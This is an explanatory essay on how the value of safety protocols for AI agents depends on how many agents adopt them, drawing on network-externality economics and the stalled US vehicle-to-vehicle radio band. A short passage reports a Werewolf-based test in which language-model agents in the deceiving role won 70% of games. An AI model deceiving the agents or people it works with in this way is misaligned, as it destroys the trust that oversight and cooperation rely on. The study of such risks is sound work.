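# Safety protocols that only work if every AI agent adopts them

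## What does it mean for a safety measure to depend on everyone adopting it?

Some safety measures protect whoever installs them, while others work only if the parties a user deals with have installed them too. Cars have both kinds. A car that brakes when its own radar detects something in the way is safer from the start, even if no other car has radar. Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is a radio system in which each car broadcasts its position, speed and braking to nearby cars. It can warn a driver of a car hidden behind a corner, but only if that car also has a V2V radio, so the first person to buy one gets no benefit from it.

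The same division applies to safety measures for AI agents, which are beginning to deal with agents from other companies. A company can restrict its own agent whatever other companies do, but a signed proof of who owns an agent is useful only if the parties the agent deals with know how to check it.

### Agents, protocols and the adoption share

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an AI agent as a system that works in a loop. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans a step towards a goal, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense. Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect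 what the other does or knows, whether by sending it a message or by editing a file that both read.

A protocol is a shared set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) note in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the line between a protocol and a standard is blurred, because a protocol often becomes a standard simply by being widely adopted. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for how AI agents exchange messages with tools, users or each other. Two common examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines MCP as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, agents from different organisations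 can use A2A to discover each other's capabilities, communicate, delegate tasks and collaborate.

Both exist mainly to let systems work together, and neither makes an agent safe by itself. But safety measures can build on a common format. Bucknall and colleagues mention attribution (establishing which agent did what), oversight and certification as examples.

The adoption share, written p, is the fraction of a population, such as cars, agents or servers, that uses a given protocol. It should count only working implementations because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, implementers can depart from a protocol's specification. An agent that advertises a security check but skips it should not count toward p.

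It also matters which population of agents is meant. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance applies to the agents that interact. An organisation that runs every agent can simply decide to set p to 1. Organisations that share a platform can make a protocol a condition of joining. On the open internet, nobody can compel adoption. The same measure may therefore work fully inside a bank but be nearly useless outside it.

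### Five adoption curves

An adoption curve shows how the total benefit of a measure rises as p, the share of parties that adopt it, goes from 0 to 1. Let B(p) be the benefit at share p, as a fraction of the benefit at full adoption. For simplicity, suppose that all parties have the same number of encounters, meet at random, and run the same risk each time.

For an own-benefit measure such as the radar, B(p) = p because each adopter gets the same protection whatever the others do. Equipping a tenth of the cars therefore yields a tenth of the full benefit.

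A pairwise measure works only when both parties to an encounter have it. In a random encounter, each party has the measure with probability p, so the chance that both have it, and therefore B(p), is p². ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication* reports that the trade association ITS America applies the same rule to V2V, putting the chance of two equipped vehicles meeting at roughly the square of the equipped share.

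Because coverage is the square of the adoption rate, the measure does little when few agents adopt it. It covers 1% of encounters at 10% adoption, 25% at 50%, and 81% at 90%. The first 10% of adoption adds one percentage point of coverage, while going from 80% to 90% adds seventeen. Adoption must reach about 71% before the measure covers half of all encounters. At 50% adoption, half of all encounters are between a party that has the measure and one that lacks it, so one party bears the burden of a measure that does not work in that encounter.

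The benefit to each adopter grows linearly with adoption. If a fraction p of agents have adopted the measure, it protects each adopter in a fraction p of its encounters. Bucknall and colleagues likewise write that the benefit of adopting a protocol is proportional to the number of existing adopters. The total benefit across all adopters therefore grows with the square of their number. Economists use the term "network externality" for the effect of one party's adoption on the value that other adopters get.

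Random meeting is the assumption most likely to fail, and for agents it may fail in a helpful direction, because companies, unlike drivers on a road, can choose whom they deal with. If a share p of agents adopt the protocol, and a share h of adopters' encounters are with other adopters, the covered share of all encounters is p × h. Under random meeting h equals p, so coverage is p². If 10% of agents adopt a protocol but do half their business among themselves, coverage is 5%, five times the 1% expected under random meeting. If they deal only with each other, coverage is p, and a pairwise measure works much like an own-benefit one for adopters.

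A threshold measure does almost nothing below some adoption share and then improves quickly. Take a shared pool of reputation reports, where an agent looks up how a stranger has behaved before dealing with it. Suppose a record becomes usable once it holds five reports, and the stranger has had twenty past encounters, each of which leaves a report only if the other side takes part in the pool. B(p) is then the probability of at least five successes in twenty tries, each with chance p. At 5% adoption that is about 0.3%, at 10% it is 4%, at 25% it is 59%, and at 50% it is over 99%. (The numbers five and twenty are invented. Other choices move the steep part to the left or right.)

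This threshold differs from critical mass, the adoption share above which further adoption sustains itself. Critical mass depends on what people decide, not just on what the measure does. The US road-safety regulator was worried about critical mass when it proposed making V2V radios compulsory. It wrote in the Federal Register (2017) that without a mandate, a critical mass of equipped vehicles "would take many years to develop, if ever".

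Some safety measures deliver most of their benefit even when few parties adopt them. Suppose twenty agents use the same tool from a public directory, and an attacker has tampered with it. If any one of them inspects the tool before use and reports it, the directory's operator can withdraw it in time to protect the rest. If a share p of all agents inspect their tools, the chance that at least one of these twenty does is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 64% at 5% adoption and 88% at 10%.

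The limiting case is what economists call best shot, where only the largest single effort counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city with several walls, where only the highest matters. With two defenders making efforts x₁ and x₂, the city's safety depends on max(x₁, x₂). In Varian's model, only the defender with the most to gain relative to cost makes any effort, and the other free-rides. Still, one willing party is enough to get started, whereas a radio is useful only if someone else has one.

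A weakest-link measure fails if a single party defects, so its benefit B(p) is 1 when the share of adopters p is 1, and 0 otherwise. A confidential plan that fifty agents can read stays confidential only if none of them passes it on. Hirshleifer (1983) named the rule in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The protection available to everyone is the minimum that anyone provides, so any individual can lower it for the whole group. In Varian's version, a city has one wall of uneven height, attackers come over at the lowest point, and safety depends on min(x₁, x₂).

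A measure that everyone must adopt tends to become less reliable as the number of parties grows. If each of a thousand parties independently complies with probability 99.9%, the chance that all of them comply is about 37%. Varian reaches a related result by modeling the parties' costs. The party with the highest cost of effort sets the reliability of a weakest-link system, and a larger group is likely to include a party whose cost is even higher. Adding parties therefore makes the system less reliable when their costs differ, but changes nothing in the model when the parties are identical. A population of AI agents from many companies, with different ages and budgets, will include many with unusually high costs.

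| Curve | B(p) | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-benefit | p | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Pairwise | p² | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| Threshold (five reports from twenty encounters) | chance of at least 5 successes in 20 | 4% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Few-suffice (one inspector among twenty) | 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Weakest-link | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

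Real measures will often fall between these cases. Suppose a task passes through ten agents, and investigators can reconstruct what happened only if all ten kept a log. At an adoption rate of p, the chance of a complete record is p¹⁰, which is 35% at 90% adoption and 0.1% at 50%. This is the pairwise argument with ten parties instead of two. As the number who must cooperate grows towards the whole population, the curve approaches the weakest-link curve.

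### When "every agent" means every agent

The weakest-link curve is the only one on which every agent must adopt the measure. People who write about agent protocols tend to state the requirement more loosely. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the consensus document that followed. They wrote that the effectiveness of protocols for AI agents depends on industry-wide adoption, and concluded that companies and countries that otherwise compete have a mutual interest in standardising them. They also warned that agent providers may fail to converge on common standards or to abide by them.

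"Industry-wide" could describe a pairwise, threshold or weakest-link measure. Bucknall and colleagues describe a harsher case when discussing why secure protocols spread slowly. Implementing one may be manageable, but the benefit to each party is negligible unless all the others implement it too.

At 95% adoption, a pairwise measure covers about 90% of encounters, while a weakest-link measure achieves nothing. A handful of volunteers can make a few-suffice measure worthwhile this year, but they would waste their money on a threshold measure unless they had reason to expect enough others to join. So the first question about any proposed protocol is how its benefit changes with adoption, and the second is how many agents use it.

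### Late adopters and attackers

The adoption share doesn't show why some parties lack the measure. Some run old software, find the cost too high, or are waiting to see what others do, while others intend harm. Making a protocol cheaper and better documented will bring in many late adopters, but it won't persuade attackers.

Unlike a late adopter, an attacker also responds to the defence. Varian models this by letting the probability that a system works depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost relative to what is at stake is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep it at that level. An attacker may even adopt the protocol if a valid credential is the easiest way in, so a high adoption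 share does not prove that the adopters are honest.

Hostile refusal limits the benefit of any measure that keeps improving up to full adoption. If 2% of agents will never adopt a pairwise measure, which works only when both agents in an encounter have adopted it, the measure can cover at most about 96% of encounters. It would probably prevent a smaller share of the harm, because the most dangerous encounters are likely to be among the other 4%. A single hostile refuser defeats a weakest-link measure, so such a measure makes sense only where somebody can keep all hostile parties out of the population.

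Within a single encounter, an agent may be unable to tell a counterpart that is merely out of step from one that is attacking. Reid and colleagues warn that agents lose this ability in open environments, where no authority vouches for strangers. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find a hidden enemy among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown counterpart as untrusted.

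Following that advice excludes fewer honest agents as p rises. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 agents are hostile and have no credential, and an adopter turns away every agent without one. If 10% of the 990 honest agents have adopted, the adopter turns away 891 honest agents and 10 hostile ones, so about 1% of those it turns away are hostile. If 90% have adopted, it turns away 99 honest agents and the same 10 hostile ones, so about 9% are hostile. At 99%, it turns away about ten honest agents along with the ten hostile ones.

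## Why can a standard that would benefit everyone fail to be adopted?

In a 1974 paper, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, studied how a telephone company could launch a video calling service that would be worthless to its first customer. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, an introduction to a reprint of the paper, credits it with laying the foundation for the economics of network externalities, though Rohlfs never used the term.

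Rohlfs looked for groups of users that are stable at a given price, meaning that every member wants to keep the service and nobody outside wants to join. The same people facing the same price can form several such groups. Suppose each person wants the service only if three of their five main contacts have it. Then it is stable for either nobody or everybody to have the service, and tastes and prices don't determine which happens. Rohlfs wrote that in practice this could mean "the difference between marketing success and failure".

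### A model with a tipping point

A pairwise safety measure has the same problem. Suppose an adopter gains b in a year if every party it meets has the measure, and the measure costs it c. If the measure works in a fraction p of its encounters, the adopter's net gain is b × p − c. We can use the invented values b = 100 and c = 30.

An agent that adopts alone loses 30, while universal adoption gives each agent a net gain of 70. At 20% adoption an adopter gains 20 and pays 30, so adopters start to leave. At 40% it gains 40 and pays 30, so others start to join. The balance lies at p = c/b, here 30%, which is the tipping point or critical mass. Below it adoption shrinks to nothing, and above it adoption grows until everyone has the measure. Both ends are stable, because one agent acting alone loses by leaving either of them. (Experimenters have since found tipping points in groups of language-model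 agents.)

Partial adoption can be worse than none. Averaged over adopters and non-adopters, the net gain is 100p² − 30p, where p is the share that adopts. This is negative at every share between zero and 30%, and lowest at 15%. Rohlfs reached a similar conclusion about giving away a new service to attract customers: "Half measures are worse than useless." If the giveaway stops short of critical mass, demand falls back to zero.

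The tipping point is lower if a measure benefits an agent even when it meets no other adopter. If that benefit is worth 10, the tipping point falls from 30% to 20%. If it is worth more than 30, there is no tipping point and the measure spreads by itself. A designer may therefore increase adoption more by adding a modest feature that works alone than by improving the part that requires two adopters.

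Rohlfs also distinguished a service's viability from its start-up problem. A service is viable if some group of users would pay enough to cover its costs. The start-up problem is how to reach that group from nothing. In the model above, a measure that costs 120 attracts nobody because it is not worth having, while one that costs 30 may attract nobody because nobody else has it. Since the two failures look the same from outside, anyone who says that a protocol is stuck, as the US road-safety regulator said of V2V, has to show that it would be worth its cost if everyone used it.

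### When the parties differ

Real adopters don't all face the same cost. If b stays at 100 and the average cost at 30, but costs are spread evenly between 20 and 40, the tipping point drops to 25% because the agents with the lowest costs are willing to join earlier. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 60, there is no tipping point. At 1% adoption, every agent with a cost below 1 wants to join, which is 1.7% of the population. Once they join, every agent with a cost below 1.7 wants to join too, and this continues up to full adoption. The average cost is the same in each case, so getting started depends on how many agents can adopt at very low cost.

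Differences in benefit can have the opposite effect. In Rohlfs's main example, everyone pays the same price, but the values people place on a complete network are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a share f subscribe, the least keen subscriber values the service at 100f(1 − f), so a group of subscribers stays the same size only where this equals the price. At a price of 16, that happens at 20% and at 80%. The critical mass is 20%, and growth stops at 80% because the remaining fifth don't value the service enough to pay for it.

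At any price above 25, no group of subscribers is stable. Suppose the price is 30 and everyone starts as a subscriber. The 30% who value the service at less than 30 leave. The smaller network is worth less to those who stayed, so more of them leave, and the share of people subscribed falls from 70% to 57%, 48%, 37%, 19% and then zero. Yet 70% of the population would have paid 30 for the complete network. A mandate could keep everyone subscribed, but the people who value the service at less than its price would be paying for the others' benefit.

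It also matters who adopts first. Rohlfs pointed out that people mostly talk to a few contacts, so a group of two or three may be enough to keep a service going. The telephone made much of its early progress as a private line between two such contacts. Schmalensee sees the same strategy in Facebook's launch, one university at a time. In the tipping model, suppose 50 agents out of 1,000 do 80% of their business with each other. If they adopt together, each gains 80 and gives up 30, although p is only 5%. Adoption may then stop there, since an outsider that has 5% of its encounters with the group would gain 5 and give up 30.

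### Sponsors, expectations and rival standards

A sponsor can pay the early adopters' costs until enough agents have joined that the measure benefits each of them more than it costs. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and the measure costs each adopter 30 a year. Paying the full cost for 310 agents for a year takes 9,300, after which each further agent gains by joining. Paying for only 250 takes 7,500 and has no lasting effect, because when the money runs out, each of them would be paying 30 for a benefit of 25, and so leaves.

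Rohlfs also considered a low introductory price that rises with the number of users, so the seller doesn't have to guess whom to sign up. If the price rises no more than proportionally with the share of users, nobody who joins has a reason to leave later. In the tipping model, a sponsor could charge adopters 30 × p and cover the rest of the cost. An adopter would then gain 70 × p, which is positive from the start, and would pay the full 30 once everyone had joined.

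A guarantee could be even cheaper. The sponsor promises to cover any adopter's losses if the share of agents adopting the measure stays below 30%. If the agents believe the promise, adopting carries no risk, and if they all adopt, the sponsor pays nothing. But the sponsor will pay a lot if it has misjudged how many agents would find the measure worthwhile.

Few parties have a reason to take such a risk. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, define a sponsor as someone who holds property rights in a technology and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it. A sponsor accepts early losses in the hope of profiting once its standard has won. Katz and Shapiro found that when only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one may win even if it is inferior. When neither has a sponsor, the one that is better today is likely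 to dominate. An open safety protocol could lose in both cases, because nobody owns it and it may be worth little until later.

Buyers' expectations can partly replace a sponsor in getting a standard adopted. In the model from *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), people must buy before they know how many others will. Each is willing to pay r + v(yᵉ), where r is the buyer's own taste for the product and v(yᵉ) is the value of a network of the expected size yᵉ. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which expectations come true, and there may be several if the firms' products don't work together. For example, if buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which leads it to dominate.

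If all the products are compatible, there is only one possible outcome, provided some buyers would want the product even without a network. A safety measure that helps only when both parties adopt it has no such buyers. If everyone expects nobody to adopt it, they can still turn out to be right, even when there is only one standard.

Rival standards make it harder for adoption to start because they split the adopters. Suppose half of all agents adopt the measure, split equally between two incompatible versions. Each adopter can use its version in 25% of encounters and loses 5, whereas with a single standard it would gain 20. If everyone adopts but the split remains, each agent gains 20 instead of 70. Running both versions would then give it 100 for a cost of 60, a net gain of 40. Software that can run two protocols side by side can therefore overcome the split, though each group would rather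 leave the extra cost to the other.

The firms behind the standards may not want to make them compatible. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. In their model, the firms' combined gain from compatibility is smaller than society's.

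### Waiting for others to move

In the tipping model, agents look only at how many others have adopted so far. Forward-looking agents might do better. In the mid-1980s, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could get stuck with an old standard when a better one was available, a failure they called excess inertia.

A 1985 analysis concluded that firms will always adopt a standard that would benefit them all, provided they have identical preferences and complete information. Suppose ten agents decide one after another, and each choice is visible and final. If the first nine have adopted, the tenth gains by adopting too. The ninth can work this out, so it adopts if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so the first can safely adopt because it can predict that the others will too.

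A standard that would benefit everyone can still fail when the parties are unsure what the others want. Suppose adopting puts a burden of 30 on each of two agents, and each gains 100 if both adopt. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other would never adopt, perhaps because it would find adoption too burdensome. Each has one chance to lead and, if the other leads, one chance to follow. Leading has an expected value of 60% × 100 − 30 = 30. Waiting is worth 70 if the other leads and nothing if it doesn't, so an agent will wait if it thinks the chance of the other leading is above 43%. Two agents that both want the standard can therefore both wait, leaving it unadopted.

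Talking frankly would solve the problem for these two. It is less reliable when some parties prefer the old standard, because they have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance to switch.

Farrell and Saloner identified another cause in a 1986 paper: the installed base of equipment or software already in use. In their model, new users arrive steadily, while existing users can't switch quickly. The first newcomers to choose the better technology bear most of the burden of temporary incompatibility. If 900 agents use an old protocol and 100 newcomers choose a new one, each newcomer can use it in about 10% of encounters, so it gains 10 and loses 30. Their choice would make the new protocol more attractive to the next hundred, but the first hundred have no reason to count that benefit.

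A new technology can also be adopted too quickly. Newcomers may rush to it without considering the harm to users of the old one, who are left on a shrinking network. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum, and it means that a slow move to a new standard is not always a mistake. They also found that a temporary price cut by the incumbent could keep a rival out permanently, and that announcing a product early could decide which technology won.

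### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma?

In all these cases adoption is a coordination problem, because the parties want to adopt if enough others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

A safety measure becomes a prisoner's dilemma when it mainly protects people other than the adopter, including those who refuse to adopt it. For example, a filter that stops an agent from passing on malicious instructions hidden in its messages might cost 30 and save the agent's own operator 10. If all the other agents run the filter, the agent avoids a further 60 of harm, whether or not it runs one too. The table compares this filter with the pairwise measure.

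| The agent's choice | Pairwise measure, all others adopt | Pairwise measure, no others adopt | Filter, all others adopt | Filter, no others adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 70 | −30 | 40 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

With the pairwise measure, the agent should do what the others do. With the filter, the agent is 20 better off refusing whether or not the others adopt it, so everyone refuses and gets 0, even though each would get 40 if all adopted it.

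The pairwise measure and the filter therefore need different remedies. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) discusses three ways of coordinating on a compatibility standard, including negotiating in a committee before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, and having one party commit itself so that the others follow. Either of these can work for the pairwise measure, because nobody gains by breaking the agreement afterwards. Neither is enough for the filter, since a party that promised to run it would still save 20 by switching it off. Somebody has to impose a penalty, pay a subsidy, or refuse to deal with agents that lack the filter.

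### Interdependent security

Many security measures protect both the adopter and its neighbours. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther modelled this in the early 2000s and called it interdependent security. Their standard example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening catches a bomb in a bag that the airline's own passengers check in, but not one in a bag transferred from another airline.

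Suppose there are two airlines, and a bomb would cost either of them 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb from its own passengers. If the other airline doesn't screen, the first also has a 20% chance of receiving a bomb from it. (The numbers are again invented, and far higher than real risks.) The model depends on the fact that an airline can lose its aircraft only once.

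If the other airline screens, screening removes the only remaining risk and is worth 10% × 1,000 = 100. If the other doesn't, screening helps only in the 80% of cases where a transferred bomb wouldn't destroy the plane anyway, so it is worth 80% × 100 = 80. If neither airline screens, each faces a 28% chance of disaster, an expected loss of 280. The outcome depends on what screening costs.

| Cost of screening | What the airlines do |
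|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen, whatever the other does |
| 80 to 100 | Each screens only if the other does (coordination problem) |
| 100 to 280 | Neither screens, though both would be better off if both did (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 280 | Neither screens, and screening isn't worth its cost even if both do it |

Changing the price of a measure can therefore turn one problem into the other. A subsidy that lowers the cost of screening from 150 to 90 won't lead either airline to screen alone, but it makes an agreement between them self-enforcing.

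Heal and Kunreuther's other main idea is that a small group can tip everyone else into adopting a standard. Suppose there are ten airlines, two large and eight small, and each faces the same 10% risk from its own passengers. An unscreened large airline passes on a bomb to each of the others with a probability of 10%, and a small one with a probability of 0.5%. Screening costs 90. If nobody screens, screening is worth about 86 to a large airline and 78 to a small one, so nobody starts. If someone pays one large airline 4 to begin, screening becomes worth 96 to the other large airline, which adopts it. Screening is then worth about 97 to each small airline, so they adopt it too. Once all ten screen, screening is worth 100 to the first airline, which no longer needs the subsidy.

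This works because the first airline created much of the risk the others faced. Paying a small airline to screen would have changed almost nothing. A campaign to spread a security measure should therefore start with the parties whose failures do the most damage to others, even if other parties are more eager to adopt it.

Some measures, such as vaccination, protect the adopter from every source of harm, including its neighbours. The incentive to adopt them falls as adoption rises, because the danger recedes. Suppose adopting brings a benefit of 100 × (1 − p), where p is the share that has already adopted, and a burden of 30. Adoption then grows from zero without any help but stops at 70%, because the remaining 30% would gain less than the burden of adopting.

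### Safety investment by competing developers

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies network effects to the companies and states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Young argues that shared safety investments, such as verification systems, become more valuable as more developers take part. In Young's model, each developer repeatedly chooses how much to spend and whether to share what it learns. Sharing adds to a common stock of knowledge, and auditors check some developers at random.

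Young argues that all the developers can keep cooperating if the benefits of sharing are large enough, verification is affordable, and punishment is credible. The argument depends on the developers interacting repeatedly, so that a defector later loses what it gained. The figures are assumptions, including the 80% chance that an audit detects a defector.

Young's players are a few developers deciding how to conduct a race, whereas a pairwise protocol involves many agents, which gain only when they meet another adopter. In Young's equations, most of the benefit of the common knowledge goes to every developer whether it shares or not, and only a small extra term depends on the developer's own sharing. Safety investment therefore looks more like the filter than like a V2V radio. This also explains why Young's proposals rely on audits, sanctions and excluding defectors from the shared pool, none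 of which a pure coordination problem would need.

### Are real markets like this?

In *Network Externality*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1994) call network externalities "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented". They accept that many products become more useful as more people use them, and call this a network effect. They reserve the word "externality" for cases where the market fails because nobody can capture the gains from a larger network. They argue that such cases are much rarer than the models imply.

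One of their reasons concerns prices. If more people buy computers and chips become cheaper as a result, each buyer benefits from the others' purchases. But in a longer 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this either moves money from one party to another or reflects a fault in the chip industry, and that subsidising computer buyers would be the wrong response to both. They added that almost any purchase changes some price, so counting such effects as externalities would make nearly every market a candidate for a tax or a subsidy.

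The other reason is that a network often has an owner, who gains from its growth and can afford to attract the first users with low prices. Similarly, a landlord who owns several neighbouring buildings has good reason to maintain all their exteriors. Liebowitz and Margolis were equally sceptical about lock-in. They argued in 1990 that there was only poor evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout was better than QWERTY, the textbook case of an inferior standard that survived because everyone had learned it.

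*Defending the concept of network externalities* (1995) answered the critics directly, and the earlier models also partly address their argument. Katz and Shapiro had found that the owner of a large network tends to resist compatibility, so ownership may solve the problem within a network but create another between networks. But the defenders were cautious about policy too. In a 1994 survey that Schmalensee quotes, Katz and Shapiro wrote that economists were "far from having a general theory of when government intervention is preferable".

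The argument about prices hardly applies to pairwise safety measures, because a second car's radio makes the first car's radio useful directly, without changing any prices. The argument about ownership is stronger. A company that runs a platform for agents could pay the first adopters of a safety protocol and recover the money from a safer platform, but the open internet has no such owner.

A bad outcome lasts longer when it is harder to reverse. Schmalensee argues that lock-in is much less likely when users can switch easily or use several networks at once, and notes that Facebook overtook MySpace despite MySpace's early lead. A V2V radio built into a car stays there for the life of the car, whereas an operator can often add a protocol to an agent through a software update and keep the old one running. A new safety protocol is therefore easier to try but also easier to drop, so an agent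 protocol that falls short of critical mass may lose its early adopters faster than V2V would.

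## Why did vehicle-to-vehicle communication stall and lose most of its spectrum?

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies in the United States, set aside a band in which cars could exchange safety messages. Carmakers hardly used it, and in 2020 the FCC gave 60% of it to Wi-Fi and similar devices. Three years later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, dropped its plan to require vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios.

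### A reserved band with no cars in it

The 1998 Transportation Equity Act required the FCC to consider, by the start of 2000, how much spectrum "intelligent transportation systems" would need. In October 1999 the FCC assigned them 75 megahertz (MHz), the frequencies between 5.850 and 5.925 gigahertz. A band's width limits how much data radios can send through it at once. Judge Walker (2022) recounted the assignment in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, an appeals court case about the band.

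In 2004 the FCC required all radios in the band to use dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a technology derived from Wi-Fi. It predicted rapid deployment, and transport officials expected DSRC services to be on sale in 2005, but no carmaker installed the radio until 2017. Skorup (2019) collected these missed forecasts in *The Department of Transportation Should Maintain Strict Tech Neutrality for V2X Devices*, a Mercatus Center paper arguing against compulsory DSRC. The center is a free-market research group at George Mason University. Skorup adds that only a few firms, most of them small, built prototypes. Commercial interest was so low before 2014 that the Department of Transportation took the lead in developing the devices.

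Other users soon became interested in the band. By 2013 the FCC was considering whether to open more of the surrounding spectrum to Wi-Fi, and the trade association ITS America warned that the uncertainty threatened to derail DSRC.

NHTSA announced plans in 2014 to require V2V radios in new cars and light trucks. It asked for comments on whether a mandate was necessary, whether DSRC was suitable, and how to protect security and privacy, according to *V2V Announcement*, a 2017 briefing from the law firm Wiley. Meanwhile, public agencies were installing roadside radios that exchange messages with equipped cars. Utah DOT's *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021) mentions three pilot projects that the federal government commissioned in 2015, and rapid growth after a 2016 campaign to connect traffic signals.

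In September 2016 the body that sets cellular standards completed the first version of a rival radio standard, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X). C-V2X can send messages directly between cars without a cell tower, but it cannot exchange them with DSRC radios.

Three months later NHTSA proposed to require V2V in all new light vehicles. It published the proposal on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. The rule would have let carmakers use a different radio only if it worked with DSRC, so a car with C-V2X alone would not have complied.

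### Toyota's plan and the spectrum loop

NHTSA received 492 comments. Most of the 100 or more organisations supported a mandate, while most of the 350 or more individuals were worried, mainly about cybersecurity, privacy and sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. About twenty automotive organisations discussed the FCC's ideas for sharing the band. According to NHTSA's later notice in the Federal Register (2023), the general view was that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the FCC changed the rules for the band.

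*Government won't pursue talking car mandate*, an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public in November 2017, reported that the Trump administration had quietly set the proposal aside. The Department of Transportation replied that it had made no final decision. But the government's regulatory agenda listed the proposal under "long-term actions", which Wiley's lawyers took as a sign of low priority.

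A few carmakers went ahead without a mandate. General Motors put DSRC in its 2017 Cadillac CTS, and Toyota (2018) announced in April 2018 that it would start fitting the radio to its US cars in 2021. Toyota hoped to cover most of its range by the mid-2020s and urged all other carmakers to join in. The FCC responded with a letter that SemiWiki, a chip industry blog, called extraordinary and summarised as a caution to weigh such a large investment against newer options such as C-V2X.

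A year later Toyota halted the plan. ITS International reported that Toyota told the FCC it had seen no significant production commitments from other carmakers and that the rules for the band had become even more uncertain. Carmakers were divided between DSRC and a cellular system (Shepardson, 2019, *Toyota abandons plan to install U.S connected vehicle tech by 2021*).

Toyota's retreat then weakened the case for keeping the band. *FCC Encouraged to ‘Stay the Course’ and Keep 5.9 GHz Spectrum*, an article in the state highway officials' AASHTO Journal, traced doubts about DSRC at the FCC partly to Toyota's pause, which the company had blamed partly on a lack of federal support for keeping the band. Low use weakened the industry's claim to the spectrum, which gave carmakers another reason not to use it.

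The earlier tipping model illustrates how much such doubt can matter. An adopter in that model gives up 30 and gains up to 100, so adoption sustains itself above 30%. If carmakers think they have only an even chance of being able to keep using the radio, the most they can expect to gain falls to 50 and the tipping point rises to 60%, even though the radio works as well as before.

### The FCC divides the band

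The FCC proposed splitting the band in December 2019 and adopted the plan on 18 November 2020. It opened the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi routers and other unlicensed devices and kept the upper 30 MHz for transport, which had to move from DSRC to C-V2X. Three commissioners approved the decision and two concurred (FCC, 2020).

According to its summary in the Federal Register (2021), the FCC split the band because the transport industry had used it less widely than expected, Wi-Fi would bring large benefits, and core safety functions still needed some spectrum of their own.

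The FCC valued the extra Wi-Fi capacity at $17.2 billion for 2023 to 2025. The new spectrum made room for a third 80 MHz channel, for example, in addition to the two already in common use. Averaging over channels of different widths, the FCC calculated that Wi-Fi traffic would grow by 8.4%. It then multiplied the extra gigabytes by what internet providers earn per gigabyte. Much of the Wi-Fi equipment in homes would need only a software update to use the new frequencies.

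The only cost the FCC counted was the expense of moving existing licensees into the upper 30 MHz, which transport groups put above $500 million. The FCC left out the possible future benefits of a wider band because it thought 30 MHz was enough for core safety functions and considered further uses too uncertain. A technology that works only when both parties have it tends to do badly in such a comparison, because most of its value comes only after adoption passes critical mass.

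Carmakers tried to break the loop through their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. It offered to put at least five million radios in vehicles and at roadsides within five years, but only if the FCC kept the whole band for transport. The FCC would not keep reserving the spectrum for radios that might never be deployed. The offer was also small for a technology that works only when both vehicles have it. Even if all five million radios had gone into cars, less than 2% of the roughly 280 million vehicles on American roads would have had one. By the p² rule, both vehicles would have had one in about one encounter in 3,000.

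The FCC also decided that the band should have a single technology. It accepted arguments that C-V2X had better range and reliability than DSRC, and would spread faster because new cars generally already contained cellular chips. Some state and local agencies wanted both radios tested first, but the FCC said that further delay would not serve the public. Its decision settled which radio cars should use for safety messages in the band, but it did not solve the start-up problem, because it did not require any car to send those messages.

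### How much did V2V lose?

Losing 45 of its 75 MHz hurt basic V2V less than one might expect, because the original plan had set aside only 20 MHz for avoiding collisions between vehicles and other public safety uses. Walker also cited the Department of Transportation's 2017 analysis, which found that applications able to prevent a large proportion of crashes might need only 10 MHz.

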